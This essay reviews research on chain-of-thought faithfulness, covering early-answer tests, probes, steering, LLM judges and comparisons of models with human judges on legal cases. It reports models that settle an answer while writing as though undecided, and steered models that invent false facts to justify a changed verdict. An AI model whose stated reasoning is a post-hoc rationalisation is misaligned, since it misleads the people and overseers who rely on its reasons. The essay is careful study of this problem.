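The early-answer test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a language model reason through multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also asked for an answer with no reasoning. If the answer is the same every time, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it.

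In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. A model that can work out 0.30 × 0.24 in a single step will answer 7.2% at once, while another will need to write out the multiplication first. Reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% on algebra problems like this one. On a test of logical reasoning, cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other task except algebra, yet full reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes, as with Llama's verdicts on circuits.

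Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length, and accuracy did not rise, so extra length alone did not help this model. This helps separate the effect of reasons from the effect of length in Mahmud's experiment, where a model that gave its reasons first also had more text in which to think. However, the model Lanham and colleagues tested had not been trained to use dots to think, so the result may not hold for every model.

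*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that asking for a bare answer tests whether a model needed written reasoning, not whether the reasoning influenced its answer. A model that can multiply without writing out the steps may still rely on them when it does write them out. This request may also make the model process the question differently.

Later researchers applied the test to reasoning models. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. That average conceals very different tasks. These figures give the share of queries in which the answer changed at any point, ignoring changes that lasted only a few sentences:

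| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 76.5% | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 0% | 2.9% |

The title fits the results on tool choice but not those on mathematics. The figures also include queries in which the model changed its answer and later returned to its first one, so the number of queries in which it ended with a different answer is lower than the figures.

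Judgments that don't require calculation seem to change less than mathematical answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched the answer it usually reached after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved its performance by only 1.9 points on questions like those in its training, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong forecast with another. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested whether models refused or complied with requests, and found that turning on their thinking mode left the decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

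Moral verdicts changed even less often. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Between 1% and 9% of them changed. Some of these changes were probably chance, since a model's three verdicts under the same setting disagreed on up to seven scenarios. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, and the theory changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios. This resembles Garcia, where the rationale changed more than the list of winners did, but it is weak evidence that thinking changes the rationale, because the theory also varied on 4 to 22 scenarios under the same setting.

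In thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. A low flip rate can therefore mean either that the verdict was settled before the reasoning began or that the model did very little reasoning.

### When the first answer comes halfway through

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied these checks in eight models working on mathematics problems. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The checks used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points over the first answer.

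The first answer in this study usually came after a good deal of working, and later on harder problems, so these rates are not evidence that models decide before they reason. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer, so roughly half came before it. An appeal judge may likewise have changed her mind while writing a draft, even if she makes no corrections when she checks the finished version.

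Models settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made two large reasoning models answer partway through their reasoning, and compared those forced answers with the guesses of a third model that read only the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers accurately predicted the final answer almost from the start, long before the third model could tell where the reasoning was going. The reasoning models had settled on an answer but kept writing as though undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the guesses both started out poor and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the reasoning helped determine the answer.

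The reasoning text also contained some signs of real doubt. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in replies where the model's internal confidence had shifted a lot. This resembles Oldfather's view that writing an opinion changes nothing in an easy appeal but may change the result in a harder one.

### Predicting a verdict and changing it

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's answer from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five small models, using activations from just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers, the probes scored at least 0.98 when the models judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on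 logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

A verdict can be predictable before the reasons are written without being settled. It is predictable if the reasons the model normally writes nearly always lead to it, but it is settled only if it also remains likely after other reasons, including good arguments for the opposite side. In an invented example, 95% of a model's own lines of reasoning end in "faulty", but the model answers "correct" 60% of the time when given an argument for "correct". Its verdict of "faulty" is predictable but not settled. Similarly, Burger Court justices kept over 92% of their conference votes, though they were free to change any of them.

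Cox and colleagues' results show that models usually didn't need written reasons to reach their correct answers, but that flawed reasons could still change those answers. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with dots, it changed at most 20% of its correct answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Changes were more common when they supplied flawed reasoning for the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the flawed reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model.

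A successful prediction also doesn't show what caused the answer. An early preference might have shaped the reasons, or the facts in the prompt might have produced the preference and the reasons separately. Researchers can test for a causal effect by steering, which means adding a pattern of activations associated with one answer and checking whether the model switches to it. Cox and colleagues could often change answers this way. One model then supported its new answer by falsely stating that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, the models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

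Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. The reasoning often justified the new decision.

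In both studies, the researchers kept adding the pattern while the model wrote, so they influenced every sentence as well as the starting point. The results therefore don't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning started. Steering Qwen3-4B towards using a tool changed 62% of decisions on one test when the model reasoned first and only 29% when it did not, perhaps because more text gave the steering more chances to work. A fairer test of whether the model decides early would alter its activations only once, before the first word.

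### Where a verdict forms inside a judge

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the layers that determine the verdict in 41 LLM judges. They copied activations from one run into another, layer by layer, and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the model's layers. The verdict could not be read directly from the activations until 91% of the way through. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, at 90% to 100%.

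These percentages measure depth within the calculation of a single token, the one that gives the verdict, not progress through a written argument. A judge could write a page of reasoning and still settle the verdict token in its middle layers, so the finding doesn't show whether that reasoning affected the verdict.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that researchers can decode a piece of information from a judge's activations, that altering the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information. They establish the first two but not the third. On a test where the more attractive answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 85%, or 69% after surface features such as length were removed. The judges held information that would have supported better verdicts,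 but apparently didn't use it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows that, in four judges, activations before the verdict predicted which verdicts would change when the answers swapped places, but not that those activations caused the change.

### A model that can write the verdict at any point

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used one called LLaDA-8B to check real-world claims against supplied evidence, and compared it with two ordinary models. Asking for the reasons first made little difference to accuracy:

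| Model | Verdict-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Qwen3-8B had its thinking mode on, so it could reason before giving the verdict whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the reasons first. LLaDA-8B instead filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the reasons first, and then wrote the justification.

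Devasier then stopped LLaDA-8B from filling in the verdict until it had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy was 86.6% when a quarter of the text was written, most of it formatting, but fell to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at 90%. Often, the model's early prediction was right but changed as its own mistakes accumulated.

Two further tests separated the effect of the verdict on the reasons from the effect of the reasons on the verdict. When Devasier forced LLaDA-8B to keep a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification that defended it in 56% of cases and contradicted it in the other 44%. When the model had to give a fresh verdict based on these justifications, its accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people. One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment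 without giving a date, but the model's justification wrongly put it in September, and the model rejected the claim. LLaDA-8B normally settled on a verdict before writing its reasons, but when it had to give its verdict after the reasons, both good and bad reasons could influence it.

The fall in accuracy does not show that reasoning first is harmful in general. The justifications were only about 48 tokens long, and the enforced delay made a small model work in an order it would not otherwise have used. LLaDA-8B did slightly better when the prompt merely asked for reasons first. A human judge can also discard a bad draft argument, while LLaDA-8B had to keep every token it had filled in.

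### Reasons written to fit a label

Misleading labels can lead a model to rationalise even when the texts stay the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases with the same content, under false labels saying what kind of system had written each. When the models then saw the true labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling them to reason through accuracy, completeness and other criteria before deciding hardly lowered this rate. It fell to between 5% and 22% when the models first had to write notes quoting the texts, could not edit those notes, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. Even when a model gave the same verdict with and without labels, its explanations differed a great deal. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the note-taking procedure changed several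 things at once, including what the model could consider. But the study suggests that written reasons constrain a model more when it cannot revise them to suit the verdict.

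## The same legal cases decided by people and by language models

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir compared how three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges, decided cases where the formal rule conflicts with fairness. Having to write reasons pushed people towards the formal rule, but it made little difference to the models across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions.

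The experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of a case followed by a question. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* used the same method but tested only people. One vignette asked whether leaving plastic dispensers of drinking water counted as littering under a legal definition. Some participants read that the water was for hikers, and others read that it was for drug smugglers. In two of the four vignettes, legal practitioners favoured the more sympathetic litigant, and sympathy affected decisions even when the written reasons left out the facts that had caused it.

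People in the 2026 study balanced the law against fairness, but the models did not. When the prompt told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When it told them to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. An instruction about what to value could therefore change a model's answers far more than a request for reasons, which had little effect.

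The 50,000 decisions are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that answers the same vignette a hundred times mostly gives the same answer. The number of different cases and models matters more. All three models are also now out of date.

### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

In an earlier comparison, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that federal judges had decided in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. The defendant's character had influenced the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no effect of the defendant's character. Law students had answered much as GPT-4o did.

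Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy, but neither prompt worked. Katz and Zamir found that similar prompts made the models somewhat less rigid. The cases may explain the difference. The appeal that Posner and Saran used depended on an abstract question about what counts as aiding a crime, to which a general's remorse is irrelevant. Katz and Zamir used vignettes about a conflict between law and fairness, where the sympathetic facts form one side of the conflict.

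The two studies' findings on precedent also seem to conflict. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the appeal but had little effect on the models in the vignettes. The precedents probably served different purposes. In the appeal, the precedent was the most direct authority on an unsettled question. In the experiments on people, Katz and Zamir used earlier rulings in which a court had either followed a formal rule or departed from it. If the models were given precedents of that kind, they already had the rule to apply. A model that applies the clearest legal text it has would follow the precedent in the appeal and ignore those in the vignettes.

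Posner and Saran argue that this formalism makes GPT-4o a worse judge, because good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals because it performed nearly the same as students. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quoted this second argument with amusement. The comparison with students is weak, because students may be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable.

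### Whether GPT-4o's opinions matched its decisions

GPT-4o's opinions matched its decisions more closely than the judges' opinions matched theirs. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but invariably dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The defendant's character did not change GPT-4o's verdicts, but it had changed the judges' verdicts even though their opinions hardly mentioned it.

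This match could be a coincidence, because a model trained on published opinions would probably call sympathy irrelevant whether or not sympathy had influenced it. Eric Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, and that it is unclear whether the reasons they give motivate their decisions.

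A harder test would use a fact that influences the model but no respectable legal opinion would cite. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found such a fact, the defendant's race, in a mock-jury experiment where models showed a bias against White defendants. If a model explained those verdicts entirely by the evidence, its stated reasons would leave out an influence on the verdict, as the judges' reasons did.

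### Why reasons might change people's verdicts and not a model's

Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because she was in hospital, and the lease lets the landlord evict her. Suppose also that, when asked for a verdict without reasons, people side with the landlord 60 times in 100 and a model does so 98 times. If writing out reasons makes both more likely to enforce the lease, it could change up to 40 of the people's verdicts but only 2 of the model's, because the model rarely sides with the tenant to begin with.

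Alternatively, writing reasons might change the probability the model assigns to a verdict without changing the verdict itself. Suppose the model always prints the more probable verdict. If writing reasons raises the probability of "landlord" from 0.70 to 0.95, all 100 verdicts are still "landlord".

It is also possible that the prompt alone determines the model's verdict and the written reasons only restate it. Writing them would then have no effect, even in a case where the model could easily have reached either verdict.

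To separate these explanations, researchers could add cases in which the model rules for each side about half the time when it doesn't write reasons. They could also record the probability the model assigns to each verdict, as well as the verdict it prints.

| Explanation | Balanced cases | Probability of the verdict in the original cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model already applies the rule | Reasons change the split | Barely moves |
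| The printed verdict hides the change | Reasons change the split | Moves |
| The reasons restate the verdict | The split stays the same | Barely moves |

With reasons first, researchers would have to measure the probability over many runs, because the reasoning in a single reply usually announces the verdict.

### How much room the models had to move

The results so far mostly favour the explanation that the models already apply the rule. In a later test described in the Chicago lecture, human judges were inconsistent about which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute and sometimes made mistakes. The AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without error, so writing reasons could hardly have improved their answers. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar rigidity outside court. When the other party to a contract was in real hardship, people sometimes gave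 up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

Other instructions also fail when a model's answers are already at one extreme. In tests described by Vanderbilt Law School, researchers measured how readily models would breach a contract, with and without an instruction to act as the client's attorney. The instruction raised the tendency to breach by 24.4 points in Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21.0 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no effect on GPT-5, whose tendency to breach was already at its ceiling, so a test of GPT-5 alone might have led researchers to conclude that models ignore such instructions.

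Katz and Zamir found that when they told models to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules. These models had plenty of room to move back towards the rules, so if requiring reasons did little even then, lack of room can't be the whole explanation. But the models would presumably write reasons about justice, which might not lead them back to the rules.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tests how a rule's text and purpose affect language models' judgments of whether someone has broken it. In one vignette, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A blind man enters with a well-trained guide dog, which violates the text of the rule but does not defeat its purpose. Both text and purpose affected the models' judgments, so these models were not purely literal.

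In a further experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much effort reasoning models put into their hidden reasoning. This produced no detectable change in how most models applied rules, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to the rule's purpose at higher effort. Writing reasons had shifted people the other way, towards the formal rule. More hidden reasoning is different from a duty to justify a decision, and the experiment compared levels of effort rather than reasons with no reasons. Still, it suggests that a model's decisions can stay the same with more reasoning even when they have room to change.

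### Whether low variation hides the effect

The models in Katz and Zamir's study varied far less than people did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that GPT, Gemini and Claude also gave much less varied sentences than 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Part of this difference arises because repeated answers from one model are more like one judge deciding a case many times than like 123 judges deciding it once each.

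Low variation alone should make a change easier to detect. Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature to match the spread of human answers as closely as they could. In their first experiment, the average standard deviation, a measure of that spread, was still only 0.573 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.16 for people. Suppose that writing reasons moved the average rating by half a point in both:

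People: 0.5 / 1.16 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

GPT-4o: 0.5 / 0.573 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations

The same change would look twice as large in the model. Low variation can hide an effect only if the answer format is too coarse to show it, as when a model chooses between two verdicts and strongly favours one. Using a rating scale or recording the verdict probabilities would help show whether this happened in Katz and Zamir's experiments.

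### Whether the reasons only restate the verdict

Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions. We would expect this if the reasons merely restated the verdict, but also if the models reached the verdict by working through the rule and found nothing else relevant. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving a model a good argument for the side it ruled against and seeing whether its verdict changes. If it does, reasons can affect the model's verdict, but the model may never produce those reasons on its own.

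It also matters here whether the models wrote their reasons before or after their verdicts. If the verdicts came first, a null result would be weak evidence about decisions made after writing reasons. Depending on the settings, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also do hidden reasoning before they reply. If they did so when nobody asked for reasons, the experiment would have compared two sets of decisions that both followed reasoning.

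People who write out reasons may also follow the rule more closely because they expect critics. Models might not respond in the same way. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) note in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that a model does not hope for promotion or have a professional reputation to protect. Researchers could test this explanation by having some people write reasons and then destroy them unread. If those people still moved towards the rule, fear of critics could not be the cause.

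When Nunes and colleagues told models to answer under time pressure, some, especially smaller ones, shifted their answers as people do, even though the instruction did not reduce the computing available to them. A model asked for reasons might likewise change its answer by imitating people who expect critics.

Engel and colleagues also tested whether legal doctrine changes a model's answers. Seven models predicted how the European Court of Human Rights would decide cases on freedom of assembly, and what reasons it would give. Both were closer to the court's when the models were given relevant passages from the court's guide or a structured map of its doctrine. But this material may have given the models information they lacked, so the improvement doesn't show that having to give reasons constrained their answers. The main analysis used only 13 cases, and predicting a court's decision is a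 different task from making one.

### Newer models and real criminal cases

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested newer models on real criminal cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One recorded what the court had decided, one applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and one relied on unsupported legal grounds. Tu and colleagues then checked which of the three each model's outcome most resembled. Converting their percentages into numbers of cases, out of 128, gives:

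| Model | The court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to reason by syllogism | 87 | 23 | 18 |

When the four commercial models missed the court's outcome, they more often erred towards the statute, although for Gemini the difference could easily be due to chance. But they usually came closest to the court's outcome, so they were much less rigid than Katz and Zamir's results would suggest. They had more information than a short vignette provides, including the relevant statutes and comparable precedents. They may also have recognised some of the cases from their training, even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

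Every model had to give reasoning, so the study doesn't compare giving reasons with giving none. But it does compare Qwen's results with and without a prompt requiring a legal syllogism, which starts from the rule, adds the facts and draws the conclusion. With the syllogism, Qwen's unsupported judgments fell from 39 to 18, while its rigid ones rose only from 19 to 23. Qwen was a weaker model with more errors to correct, and its judgments moved closer to the law when it had to reason in legal form, much as those of the judges in Liu's crash case did.

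All these studies concern how a person or model applies law to a case. In most of the vignettes the facts are settled, so writing reasons can't expose a factual mistake. Working through the problem did expose such mistakes when model judges graded sums and circuits. The small effect that Katz and Zamir found is therefore no reason for developers to stop asking model judges to work through a problem before grading an answer.
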